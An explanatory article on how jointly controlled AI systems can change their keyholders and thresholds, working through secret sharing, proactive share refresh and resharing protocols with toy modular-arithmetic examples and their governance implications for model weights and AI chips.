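# Changing the keyholders and thresholds of jointly controlled AI systems

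## Jointly held keys and the rules for changing them

Joint control of an AI system means that several parties must agree before anyone can use or change it. Each party, whether a person, company or state, is a keyholder, and the number who must act together is the threshold. In a "3 of 5" scheme, any three of the five keyholders can give approval. They approve cryptographically, so a file stays unreadable or a chip stays idle until enough of them have agreed. Cryptographers worked out the basic tools decades ago, and holders of cryptocurrency use them every day. Writers on AI governance now propose them for the most capable AI systems, partly because they fear that one company, government or official could otherwise gain sole control.

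Any such scheme also needs rules for changing its keyholders and threshold. Keyholders die, leave or lose their keys, and somebody must have the power to replace them. But the power to make these changes may be enough to undo the joint control. If a system requires three of five keyholders to approve an action, a party that can appoint three of them, or cut the threshold from three to one, controls the system regardless of its everyday rules.

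### What the keys could govern

A cryptographic key is a long secret number. It can decrypt a file, or it can sign an instruction so that a machine can check where the instruction came from before carrying it out.

The most direct use of jointly held keys is to protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, explains that anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts the weights, so that an adversary who copies and inspects the whole file can recover nothing useful without the key. Joint control would apply to the custody of the key, which that paper does not cover. The keyholders need to divide only the key among themselves, and it takes up a few dozen bytes, while the weights of a large model may fill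 hundreds of gigabytes. After decryption, however, the weights are exposed in the memory of the machine that runs them, so the scheme also depends on that machine's security.

Signing keys give their holders wider control if the hardware checks signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip to check them. The processor could keep a chip from joining a large new training run until several states had approved the run, or from performing computations above a set size without an unexpired licence. Signed updates could also install new rules, and the processor could block any chip that had gone, say, three months without an update. Keyholders could therefore stop a whole data centre by declining to renew licences or sign updates.

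Other proposals concern the use of finished models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, suggests requiring multiple parties to approve access to models without guardrails. It also suggests that several people approve each order to a large group of autonomous weapons, with more approvers for larger changes of objective. For training, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that regulators might in time approve frontier runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. Such approval doesn't require cryptography, though a signing key could be used to enforce it in the chips.

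### What exists in late 2026

Nearly all of this is still only proposed. No leading developer is publicly known to have placed the keys to its weights with independent bodies. Developers instead rely on approval by two of their own employees. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a second employee must approve requests for access to its weights. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that nobody would gain access to its models "without our direct approval". Even the strictest draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps approval within one organisation. It sets out defences against the most capable state attackers and calls for two authorised people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian, to approve operations on weights or on the keys that protect them. Either cryptography that splits a secret between people or an ordinary approval workflow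 could enforce this requirement.

Requiring two employees to act together can stop a thief or a rogue colleague, but it is a weak check on the employer, who hires them both and can abolish the requirement. For AI able to automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic offers this as advice to the whole industry and declines to commit to it unilaterally. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic 2026), updated in October, lists the company's own goals, which include tighter security and a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators, but no outside keyholders. Anthropic also amends these goals itself. In May 2026, it dropped an item on data retention and delayed the deadline for a security project by four and a half months.

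Starting a large training run is one company's decision too. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run after internal evaluations suggested an upcoming model might reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI imposed the hold and could lift it. Legally, the company does have something like a second keyholder. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions and can halt a release. A court might enforce that right, but no chip or encrypted file checks for the committee's consent.

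Two experiments come closer to joint control by separate parties. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. They put an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, so that neither side could read the other's material. The evaluation took under two hours. The company and the government body enforced shared rules on each other, but only for that evaluation, and Anthropic kept its weights.

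The other experiment is Pluralis-8B, a language model of 8.6 billion parameters. The research lab Pluralis trained it across 330 contributor nodes with a system meant to preserve "collective ownership". *Agora* (2026), the technical report on the run, describes the model as seven consecutive stages, with each node working on a part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) presents a related design that aims to ensure that no participant ever has the full set of weights. This is a kind of joint possession, but the model is divided by layers, and no set number of participants must approve its use. The participants' contributions were also unequal, and at one point the live dashboard showed Pluralis itself supplying 92% of the computing power. Pluralis describes defences against hostile participants as future work.

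### Splitting one key into shares

The standard way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method encodes the key in a random polynomial and gives each holder one point on the curve. A small example with three holders and a threshold of two shows the essentials.

The arithmetic is modulo 17: numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again, so that 17 counts as 0 and 20 as 3. Let the key be 5. Whoever sets up the scheme, the dealer, picks a multiplier at random, here 3, and writes down the line

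f(x) = 5 + 3x

Holder 1 receives f(1) = 8, holder 2 receives f(2) = 11 and holder 3 receives f(3) = 14. These numbers are the key shares. The key itself is f(0), which nobody receives. Since two points fix a line, any two holders can work back to it:

- Holders 1 and 2: 2 × 8 − 11 = 5
- Holders 2 and 3: 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5
- Holders 1 and 3: (3 × 8 − 14) ÷ 2 = 5

One holder alone learns nothing about the key. Holder 1 knows that the key plus the multiplier makes 8. If the key were 6, the multiplier would be 2; if the key were 12, it would be 13, because 25 wraps around to 8. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one multiplier, and the dealer chose the multiplier at random, so all 17 keys remain equally likely. Without the wrap-around, holder 2, who knows that the key plus twice the multiplier makes 11, could tell that the key is odd.

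Real schemes replace 17 with a very large prime. A threshold of k requires a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a threshold of two uses a line and a threshold of three uses a parabola. Extra computing power does not help a group smaller than k, because its shares fit every possible key equally well.

The dealer still knows the key, unless the holders generate it together through a protocol that never reveals it to anyone. And once two holders have assembled the key, each can use it alone from then on. Threshold decryption avoids this second problem because each holder applies a share to the encrypted data and hands over only the partial result. Enough partial results together yield the decrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes such an arrangement for industrial plants that pool confidential figures,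 in which a coordinator can add up the encrypted numbers but no single plant can decrypt the total.

### Shared keys and multisignatures

A multisignature has a similar effect, but each holder creates a separate, complete key. A verifier, which may be a chip or a program, stores the number k and a list of the holders' public keys (the published counterparts that anyone can use to check a signature). The verifier carries out an instruction if it has valid signatures from at least k holders on the list.

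With a multisignature, the threshold is a setting in the verifier, whereas with a shared key it is built into the shares. This makes a multisignature easy to amend, because someone can edit the list of holders while those who remain keep their existing keys. It also leaves a record of who approved, which the output of a shared key normally does not. But anyone who can rewrite the verifier's settings can bypass the holders. Signatures also can't decrypt anything, so if the weights are encrypted, some machine has to keep the decryption key and release it when enough holders have signed. The people who maintain that machine then gain a power they were not meant to have.

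A shared key needs no such guardian. Its difficulty comes when the membership changes, because an expelled holder 3 still knows the number 14.

### Who can act and who can block

Any k of the n keyholders can act. A group can block action by refusing to take part if it has at least n − k + 1 members, because that leaves at most k − 1 others.

| Scheme | Holders needed to act | Holders needed to block |
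|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |

The number of keyholders needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the total number of keyholders, so raising the threshold for action makes blocking easier. A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal, so a 4-of-5 scheme still works after losing one share, but losing two locks everyone out.

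Whether it is safe for keyholders to block an action depends on the action. If a training run needs their approval, withholding it prevents the run from starting. But if shutting down a data centre needs their approval, withholding it keeps the data centre running, so under a 4 of 5 rule two holders could keep a dangerous system going against the wishes of the other three. If the chips instead run on licences that expire unless the holders renew them, the same two holders can stop the chips by withholding approval. What happens by default when approval is withheld can therefore matter as much as k, the number of approvals required.

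### The use rule and the amendment rule

The use rule, with threshold k, governs ordinary acts such as decrypting weights or licensing chips. The amendment rule, with threshold K, governs changes to the keyholders, the use rule and the amendment rule itself. For example, a charter might let three of five keyholders decrypt a model but require four for an amendment.

Changes come in four kinds:

- A refresh gives every holder a new share of the same key. In the toy example the three holders would move to a new random line that still passes through 5 at zero.
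- A replacement puts a newcomer in the place of a departing holder.
- A change of n adds or removes places. A fourth holder could receive f(4) = 17, which counts as 0, while the others kept their shares. Two holders could still act, but blocking would now take three instead of two, so the old members would lose blocking power although nobody had touched the threshold.
- A change of k alters the threshold. Going from two to three means a parabola instead of a line, and new shares for everyone.

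No long-lived scheme can avoid such changes. People die and retire, and some lose their keys. Others stop being trustworthy, so Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen the most trusted custodians every 13 months, and they repeat US government advice to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Thieves may also obtain a key without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors obtained an API key, the password with which software calls a model, and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. The contractors took no weights, but a stolen key share could go unnoticed in the same way.

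New parties also join. Belfield imagines a joint AI project of the United States and its allies that later absorbs the remaining projects and then seeks agreements with adversaries. Keys must also be replaced when their algorithms are broken. A large quantum computer would not break Shamir's secret sharing, because a single share contains no information about the secret, but it would break the RSA and elliptic-curve methods that many digital signatures use. Holders of those signing keys would need keys of a new type.

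The thresholds for using the system and for amending its rules can interact dangerously, in ways that differ between the two technologies. If a multisignature requires four of five holders to act but only three of five to amend the rules, three holders can vote to lower the threshold for acting to three and then act. Without a further safeguard, the real threshold for acting is the smaller of the two.

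A shared key has the opposite problem, because any group that can recover the key can also issue new shares. Suppose the toy scheme's charter requires all three holders to approve any amendment. Holders 1 and 2 can still recover the key, 5, draw a new line such as g(x) = 5 + 9x, and deal new shares to anyone they choose. The mathematics of the shares enforces k, the number of holders needed to recover the key, but not K, the number needed to approve an amendment. A stricter rule for amendments therefore needs an enforcement layer, which could be hardware, software or a legal body that checks approvals and refuses any change that has too few. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects technically enforced terms and government oversight to hold up better because no one can remove them unilaterally. An enforcement layer has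 this advantage only if its own maintainers cannot switch it off.

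## Refreshing key shares while the keyholders stay the same

The simplest change to a jointly held key is a refresh, which replaces only the shares. It guards against gradual theft. Without a refresh, a share stays valid for as long as the key is in use, so an attacker can collect shares one at a time. In a 3 of 5 scheme, someone who breaks into one keyholder's computer each month and copies the share will have a quorum after three months, without ever controlling more than one computer at once. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes this danger for services that must keep the same key for many years. Encrypted model weights could face it too, since a thief who collected enough shares could decrypt any copy of the file they had kept.

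A refresh makes the thief start again, because shares stolen before it do not fit with shares stolen after it.

### The mobile adversary

The idea goes back to *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991), which was motivated by computer viruses. The attacker in the paper can control only a fixed number of machines at a time, reading their memory and deciding what they send. Earlier work had confined the attacker to a limited set of machines for the whole life of the system, but this "mobile adversary" can switch machines after every round and may eventually have controlled all of them. When the attacker leaves a machine, the machine reboots from read-only memory and draws fresh random numbers that the attacker cannot predict. Ostrovsky and Yung proved that the network can still keep a secret if the attacker never controls more than some fixed fraction of the machines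 at once.

They did not say how large that fraction was. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gave a practical protocol that works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders at a time. The protocol divides the life of the key into periods of, say, a day or a week, and the holders refresh their shares at the start of each. If a secret must last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the time an attacker has to gather a quorum from five years to one week.

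### A refresh, step by step

Each holder picks a random polynomial of the same degree as the one that encodes the key, but with a constant term of zero, and privately sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds the values it receives and its own contribution to its old share, and erases the old share. The key is the encoding polynomial's value at x = 0, and every added polynomial is zero there, so the key does not change.

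In the toy scheme with arithmetic modulo 17, the key was 5, the line was 5 + 3x and the shares were 8, 11 and 14. Suppose holder 1 now picks 4x, holder 2 picks 9x and holder 3 picks 10x.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Dealt by holder 1 (4x) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Dealt by holder 2 (9x) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Dealt by holder 3 (10x) | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| New share | 14 | 6 | 15 |

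The three contributions add up to 23x, which is 6x modulo 17, so the new shares lie on the line 5 + 9x. Holders 1 and 2 can still recover the key, because 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. A thief who took 8 from holder 1 before the refresh and 6 from holder 2 after it gets 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. Unless the thief also knows how much the slope changed, all 17 keys remain equally likely.

A dishonest holder could use this procedure to destroy the key. If holder 1 dealt 1 + 4x instead of 4x, the shared key would change from 5 to 6 without anyone noticing. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have each dealer publish a commitment, a number that fixes the dealer's choice without revealing it. They use cryptographer Paul Feldman's method, which works with powers of a known number.

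For the toy scheme, powers of 8 modulo 103 work because they repeat every 17 steps. Holder 1, who picked the multiplier 4, publishes 8⁴, which is 79. Holder 3, who received 12, checks that 8¹² equals 79³. Both are 81, so the number is valid. If holder 1 had dealt 1 + 4x, holder 3 would have received 13, and the check would have failed because 8¹³ is 30, not 81. Anyone could find the 4 behind 79 here by trying all 17 powers. With primes of realistic size, an ordinary computer cannot feasibly find the multiplier.

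A holder who finds a mismatch broadcasts a signed accusation. Since the accuser may be lying, the accused can respond by revealing the disputed number and proving that the original encrypted message contained it. Everyone can then run the check, and all honest holders reach the same verdict. They leave out the cheater's polynomial and complete the refresh using the remaining polynomials.

### What a refresh guarantees

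The key stays secret and usable if the attacker compromises fewer than k holders in each period and at least k honest holders remain. A 3-of-5 scheme can tolerate two compromised holders in each period. A 4-of-5 scheme with three compromised holders would have only two honest ones left, too few to use the key.

A break-in during the refresh counts in both the old period and the new one. This is because a thief who sees holder 1's share change from 8 to 14 in the toy example learns that the multiplier rose by 6, and can then update any other old share.

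Refreshing shares can greatly reduce the risk that a thief collects enough of them to use the key. Suppose each holder in a 3 of 5 scheme has a 1% chance every month of losing a share to the same thief, independently of the others. Without a refresh, the thief has about a 41% chance of holding three shares after five years. With a monthly refresh that clears out any intruder, the chance falls to about 0.06%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all five holders run the same software, one flaw could expose three shares in an afternoon, too quickly for even a daily refresh to help.

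A refresh also cannot revoke a key that someone has already assembled. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) describes the same limit for signatures, where an attacker who learns a quorum's keys in one period can sign on that quorum's behalf forever, because the public key that verifiers use never changes. For encrypted weights, the holders would need to re-encrypt the file under a new key, and the old key would still open any old copy.

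A refresh also doesn't protect against a disloyal holder, who receives a new share like everyone else. If two holders in a 3-of-5 scheme work for the attacker, the attacker needs to steal only one other share in any period to reach the threshold.

### Erasing the old shares

All of this depends on holders erasing their old shares. If they keep them, a thief who breaks into one machine a month can copy the January share from each and combine them. Ostrovsky and Yung wrote that protection against mobile viruses is impossible unless machines can erase part of their memory. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, confirm that ordinary computers cannot avoid this requirement. Their construction without erasure requires quantum computers, although the messages between holders can be non-quantum.

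In a refresh, at least n − k + 1 of the n holders must honestly erase their old shares, where k is the threshold, because k surviving old shares are enough to rebuild the key. In a 3 of 5 scheme, three holders must erase. *On Dealer-free Dynamic Threshold Schemes* (Nojoumian and Stinson, 2012) gives the same minimum for schemes that raise the threshold while keeping the same key, with k as the old threshold.

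Nobody can check that the holders have deleted their old shares. A holder can show that a new share works but can't show that every copy of the old one is gone, and an automatic backup may have made a copy without the holder's knowledge. This would be a particular problem for states that distrust each other. Each could keep its old shares without losing anything, and if three in a 3 of 5 scheme did so, their old shares would still form a working quorum after every later refresh.

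### Holders who are offline

Keyholders often keep their shares on devices that stay offline for safety, which makes it hard to bring everyone together for a refresh. Kondi, Magri and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for cryptocurrency wallets in *Refresh When You Wake Up*. In the best protocols then available, if a wallet needed k holders to sign, refreshing its shares required at least k additional honest holders to be online. Bringing so many devices online together also exposes them all to attack at the same time.

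An incomplete refresh can be worse than no refresh. The slides *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, by Kondi, Magri and colleagues, show how three holders can lose a key with a threshold of two. One holder believes the refresh failed and keeps the old share. Another, coming back online later, believes it succeeded and switches to the new one. If the third holder then disappears, the real key is permanently lost, because the two remaining shares lie on different lines. In the toy scheme, combining holder 1's old share, 8, with holder 3's new share, 15, gives 13 instead of the real key, 5.

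The remedy is for honest holders to erase nothing until they all agree on whether the refresh happened. Kondi and colleagues do this for a threshold of two. The two active holders send the update privately, but nobody uses it until a related signature appears on a public ledger, where holders who were offline can find it later. They also proved that when the threshold k is higher, no protocol, even with a ledger, can guarantee this agreement if only k holders take part and all but one of them may be dishonest. A 3 of 5 scheme therefore needs more than three holders online for a refresh, or it runs some risk of losing the key.

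Slow or blocked messages cause similar trouble. The 1995 protocol relies on a common clock and a broadcast channel that reaches everyone instantly, which keyholders on different continents will not have. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh that tolerates long delays, including some caused by an attacker.

### Renewing the channels between holders

The numbers that holders send each other during a refresh must stay private, so each holder also has keys for encrypting and signing messages. A thief who breaks into a machine can copy these keys along with the share. In the toy scheme, a thief who took the message keys of holders 1 and 2 in different months could read enough later messages to work out all three multipliers, convert both stolen shares to the same period, and recover the key. Holders therefore have to replace their message keys as well as their shares.

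If a thief has a holder's old message key, the holder cannot authenticate a new key by signing it with the old one, because the thief can sign a rival key the same way. Herzberg and colleagues have holders broadcast their new keys, so that two conflicting announcements reveal the break-in and prompt another reboot. Falk, Noble and Rabin point out in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* that an attacker could keep sending rival keys and halt the system indefinitely, though without learning the secret.

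Their own solution gives each holder a device that signs messages but never releases its signing key, such as a YubiKey or the secure chip in a phone. At each refresh, a holder's partner sends a new random number, and the device signs that number together with the new message key. A thief who controlled the device last month could have made it sign false keys in advance, but could not have guessed this month's random number. The holders must already have a list of which device belongs to whom, so the security of the channels depends on whoever made that initial list.

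### Cost and frequency

Computing power is rarely the obstacle to refreshing key shares. Kondi and colleagues added their refresh to two existing programs for wallets with a threshold of two. It increased computation by 14% in one and 24% in the other, sent fewer than 200 extra bytes and needed no extra round of messages.

Refreshing shares takes more communication as the number of holders grows. In the 1995 protocol, every holder sends a private number to every other, so five keyholders send only 20 in total. Falk and colleagues keep the number of messages per holder constant however large the group, but neither version of their protocol would help a committee of five or ten states much. The version that protects only secrecy needs 22 contacts per holder to withstand an attacker who controls 40% of the group. The version that also prevents tampering tolerates a number of compromised holders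 that grows only with the square root of the group's size.

Boneh and colleagues suggest refreshing once a day. *Efficient Non-Interactive Key Refresh with Multiple Independent Refreshers for Threshold Cryptography* (Lambić, 2026) proposes a method for systems that need frequent or even continuous refresh. Daily refreshes suit servers that are always online. But officials who keep shares in vaults must take them out for each refresh, which creates another chance for theft or for a mistake that destroys the key.

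With multisignatures, a holder who changes a signing key must also get every verifier to accept the new public key. Boneh and colleagues report that this requirement limits how often firms that look after digital assets renew their keys. For AI chips, changing a key would mean updating the list of public keys in every chip. In their two-layer solution, the chips would store one permanent public key, and all the holders would have shares of the matching private key and refresh those shares. They would jointly use that private key to approve a new set of individual signing keys each period. The chips would never need updating, and each signature would still show who had signed. But all n holders must take part in approving the new set, so any one of them can block it.

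### Who controls the refresh

In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, the common clock starts each refresh, so nobody chooses when to do it. People are still needed for "system management", which means rebooting the holders' machines after a break-in, installing the correct program and distributing the public keys that holders use to recognise each other. Herzberg and colleagues call this a minimal level of trust, since the managers never see a share. But a dishonest manager could install a program that copies shares out, and a manager who did this to k holders would obtain the key.

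A dealer who stays on after setting up the scheme has more obvious power. *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary* (Alon, Galil and Yung, 1995) describes a refresh in which the dealer keeps the secret and issues new shares each period, while the holders check that the shares are valid. This makes sense for key escrow, where users keep their own keys and trustees can recover them on a court's order. It would defeat joint control of an AI model, because a developer that kept the key to refresh the shares could decrypt the weights alone.

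A dealer that issued the whole update by itself could convert any stolen old share into a current one, even without the key. Sharma and Srivastava instead have the servers contribute to the update separately, as in the 1995 protocol. They also require the servers to agree on the new set of shares before switching to it and erasing the old ones.

It also matters who controls when a refresh happens and who takes part. Postponing a refresh gives a thief more time to collect shares. Holding one while some keyholders are away, and never giving them new shares, expels them. If three holders in a 3 of 5 scheme refresh without the other two, there are still five keyholders on paper, but only three have working shares, and those three have changed the membership without a vote under the amendment rule.

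A charter could guard against this by requiring all five holders to confirm that their new shares work before anyone erases an old one. Any holder could then stall the refresh by not responding, and shares already stolen would remain useful in the meantime. A deadline would end the stalling, but it would also let the other holders leave out someone whose connection had failed or whom they had deliberately disconnected.

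## Transferring a key to new keyholders or a new threshold

Unlike a refresh, resharing can add new keyholders and change the threshold, which is the number of approvals needed. It moves a key from one group of holders to another without anyone assembling the key. The two groups may overlap or have no members in common.

### Resharing, step by step

After its refresh, the toy scheme has a key of 5, a threshold of two and three holders with the shares 14, 6 and 15, all modulo 17. Suppose the key is to move to four holders with a threshold of three. Any two of the old holders can transfer it, and in this example holders 1 and 2 do so.

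They start from the rule for recovering the key from their two shares, which is to double the first and subtract the second. Holder 1 computes 2 × 14 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Holder 2 computes −6, which is also 11 modulo 17. These weighted values add up to 22, which is 5 modulo 17, the key. Neither holder reveals its weighted value.

Each of them then splits its weighted value as if it were a key. A threshold of three requires a parabola, so holder 1 picks 11 + 2x + x² and holder 2 picks 11 + 5x + 2x². Each privately sends every new holder one point on its parabola, and each new holder adds up what it receives.

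| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 | New holder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old holder 1 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| From old holder 2 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| New share | 15 | 14 | 2 | 13 |

The two parabolas add up to 5 + 7x + 3x², so the new shares lie on a random parabola that equals 5 at x = 0. New holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key as 3 × 15 − 3 × 14 + 2 = 5. Holders 2, 3 and 4 get 6 × 14 − 8 × 2 + 3 × 13 = 107, which equals 5 modulo 17. Two new holders learn nothing about the key from their shares alone.

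The weights depend on which holders take part. If holder 2 dropped out halfway and holder 3 stepped in, holder 1's weighted value would be 4 instead of 11, and holder 1 would have to start again. In an older variant, the old holders split their unweighted shares, and the new holders apply the weights once they know whose contributions arrived.

### Catching a dishonest dealer

Suppose holder 2 splits 12 instead of 11. The numbers it sends all lie on one parabola, so they pass the commitment check from the refresh protocol. But the new shares encode 6 instead of 5. Once the old holders have erased their shares, only someone who knows that the real key is one less than the new one can recover it. With a key of realistic size, nobody could guess the difference, and holder 2 could demand a ransom to reveal it.

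Sharma and Srivastava therefore make each old holder prove that the value it splits is its current share, correctly weighted. With the toy commitments, which are powers of 8 modulo 103, others can check this without seeing the share. The old line, 5 + 9x, has the public commitments 8⁵ = 14 and 8⁹ = 76. From these, anyone can compute the commitment to holder 2's share of 6, which is 14 × 76² = 9. The commitment to its weighted share, −6, is the inverse of 9, which is 23. Holder 2's new parabola must therefore start from a value with commitment 23, and if holder 2 split 12 instead, it would have to publish 81. Sharma and Srivastava mix extra randomness into their commitments, so others cannot compare them directly in this way. Their holders instead attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that two hidden values match without revealing either.

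A dealer can also tamper with the threshold. If holder 1 added a term in x⁴ to its parabola, recovering the key would take five shares, but there are only four holders. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) warns that one participant could do this unnoticed where the software lacks a check, and that in most resharing schemes built on Feldman's commitments the key would then be unrecoverable. A dealer publishes one commitment for each coefficient, so the others can detect the tampering by checking that a parabola comes with exactly three.

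### Why a threshold is easier to lower than to raise

The new scheme requires three holders, but holders 1 and 2 can still recover the key, 5, from their old shares, 14 and 6. Raising a threshold therefore depends on the old holders erasing their shares, which nobody can verify. If a committee moves from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 because its members trust one another less, any three who kept their old shares can still act without the rest.

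Removing a member has the same weakness. If the toy committee expels holder 3, who leaves with the share 15, and holder 1 has failed to erase the old share 14, the two can still recover the key by computing (3 × 14 − 15) ÷ 2 = 5 (mod 17).

Lowering the threshold doesn't depend on erasure. Any three of the four new holders can reshare the key along a line, and from then on two are enough. *Dynamic-FROST* (Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut, which is to expose one additional share to all participants. In the toy scheme, three holders could jointly work out the parabola's value for a fictitious fifth holder, which is 13, and publish it. Three shares are still needed, but everyone has that one, so any two holders can supply the rest. Holders 1 and 2 would compute 11 × 15 + 4 × 14 + 3 × 13 = 260, which is 5 modulo 17.

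A quorum can also reshare the key to outsiders without telling the other holders. Resharing leaves the public key unchanged, which Sharma and Srivastava treat as an advantage because nothing that relies on the key has to change either. But it also means that a chip checking signatures could not distinguish the official committee from a secret second one. A later refresh by the official committee would not disable the outsiders' shares, because those shares lie on a separate polynomial. Three disloyal holders in a 3-of-5 scheme could already sign whatever an outsider wanted while they were in office, but resharing would let outsiders keep signing after those holders were removed.

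### When both committees contain attackers

The cryptographers Desmedt and Jajodia introduced the basic method in 1997, according to Schultz (2007) in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*. Schultz notes that it had no checks on the old holders, so a faulty one could leave the new group with shares of the wrong key. Wong, Wang and Wing added checks in 2002, but their protocol assumed that every new holder was honest. The new holders also could not tell which old holder had sent bad numbers, so they had to keep restarting with different sets of old holders until they found a set in which everyone was honest. The number of attempts could grow exponentially with the size of the group.

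The protocol by Zhou and colleagues, built to cope with slow networks, also became unmanageable as groups grew. Schultz cites tests in which the servers exchanged 47 kilobytes to tolerate one faulty member, 3.4 megabytes for two and 220 megabytes for three.

Schultz's own protocol avoids this exponential growth. It moves a key between any two groups over a network with unpredictable delays, as long as fewer than a third of each group is corrupt. It can also change the threshold, which Schultz regards as an assumption about how easily machines can be corrupted. For example, keyholders might raise the threshold after someone discovers a flaw in Windows and lower it again once the flaw is patched.

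Raising the threshold is also the harder case in this protocol, because the old holders may not know when they can safely erase their shares. Each new holder computes its share from points that the old holders supply, and a higher threshold requires more points. Schultz shows that the old holders may erase their shares after a transfer that looks complete, even though too few new holders received usable points. Neither group can then recover the key. If the old holders instead wait until they are certain, they may never erase their shares.

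One of Schultz's solutions sends the key through a larger temporary group at the old threshold, which gives the old holders a definite moment to erase their shares of the key. Protection is briefly weaker while the temporary group holds the key. For example, going from tolerating 8 corrupt holders to tolerating 15 requires passing the key through a group of 32 in which only 8 may be corrupt, or 25%, compared with 32% in the original group of 25.

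During a handover, an attacker can target both the old and new committees. If the threshold is three, an attacker who controls two old holders and two new ones has four shares, and a poorly designed protocol may let the attacker combine them. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by raising the threshold during the handover.

They use a polynomial in two variables, B(x, y), whose value at (0, 0) is the key. In their example with three holders and a threshold of two, it is a line in x and a parabola in y. Each old holder i normally has the slice B(i, y), and two of these slices are enough to find the key. The handover then has three steps:

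- Each old holder sends new holder j the number B(i, j). From these numbers the new holder works out the crosswise slice B(x, j). Recovering the key from crosswise slices takes three of them, because the polynomial is a parabola in that direction.
- The new holders jointly add a random polynomial that is zero at (0, 0), which makes their slices independent of the old ones.
- They exchange points on the new polynomial and turn their crosswise slices back into ordinary ones, so that two are again enough.

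During the handover, the threshold rises from k to 2k − 1. When k = 2, an attacker who controls one holder in each committee gets two shares but needs three.

Maram and colleagues lower the threshold permanently by adding virtual members who follow the protocol but publish their shares. They raise it permanently by having the new holders add a random polynomial of higher degree. In both cases, the old holders must delete their shares afterwards.

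Maram and colleagues tested the version of their protocol that runs when nobody misbehaves, using a trusted machine in place of the blockchain where members post public records. A handover among about 100 servers took 2.9 seconds in one region and 4.5 seconds across North America, Europe and Asia. With 1,001 servers in one region, it took about three minutes. For 100 servers, the members sent 2.3 megabytes in total, while Schultz's protocol would have needed 5.3 gigabytes.

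For a small committee, the protocol's limits on the threshold matter more than these figures. CHURP requires k − 1 to be less than half of n, so it works for a 3-of-5 scheme but not for a 4-of-5 scheme or the toy 3-of-4 scheme. To guarantee that the handover finishes even if k − 1 old members are dishonest, at least 2k − 1 old members must take part. In a 3-of-5 scheme, all five must take part, including any member the others are trying to remove.

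### Recent protocols

CHURP ties the number of shares needed to recover the key to the number of members who may actively sabotage the protocol. *Long Live The Honey Badger*, by Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, gets round the resulting limit on thresholds by separating the two numbers. Its method tolerates sabotage by fewer than a third of the members, but lets the threshold rise as high as the committee's size minus the number of saboteurs. A committee of five could therefore use a threshold of four and survive one saboteur. The protocol also makes no assumption about how fast messages travel. Yurek and colleagues point out that protocols with fixed deadlines must eject a member who temporarily loses connection, which makes the committee less able to withstand real attackers.

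Dynamic-FROST combines CHURP with FROST, a method by which k holders produce one ordinary-looking signature in two rounds of messages. After generating a key with FROST, the holders convert their shares into the two-variable form that CHURP needs. They then run CHURP at fixed intervals, changing the members or the threshold as needed, and sign with the latest shares between runs. Cimatti and colleagues prove that forging a signature is as hard as in FROST, but report no measurements.

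Dynamic-FROST is intended for cryptocurrency wallets that change their signers without moving funds to a new address, and for committees that approve the blocks of a private blockchain. If AI chips checked signatures on licences, the states that issue the licences could likewise admit a new member without updating any chips. However, Dynamic-FROST inherits CHURP's limit on thresholds.

Sharma and Srivastava's August 2026 protocol uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers, and they give formulas for the work it requires. To move a key from a 3-of-5 committee to a 4-of-7 one, three old holders would send 21 private numbers and publish 12 commitments and 3 proofs, which is very little work for a change that might happen once a year. But the protocol assumes a group of known prime order, which the usual version of the underlying system, CSIDH, does not generally provide, so someone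 would have to adapt it before anyone could use it.

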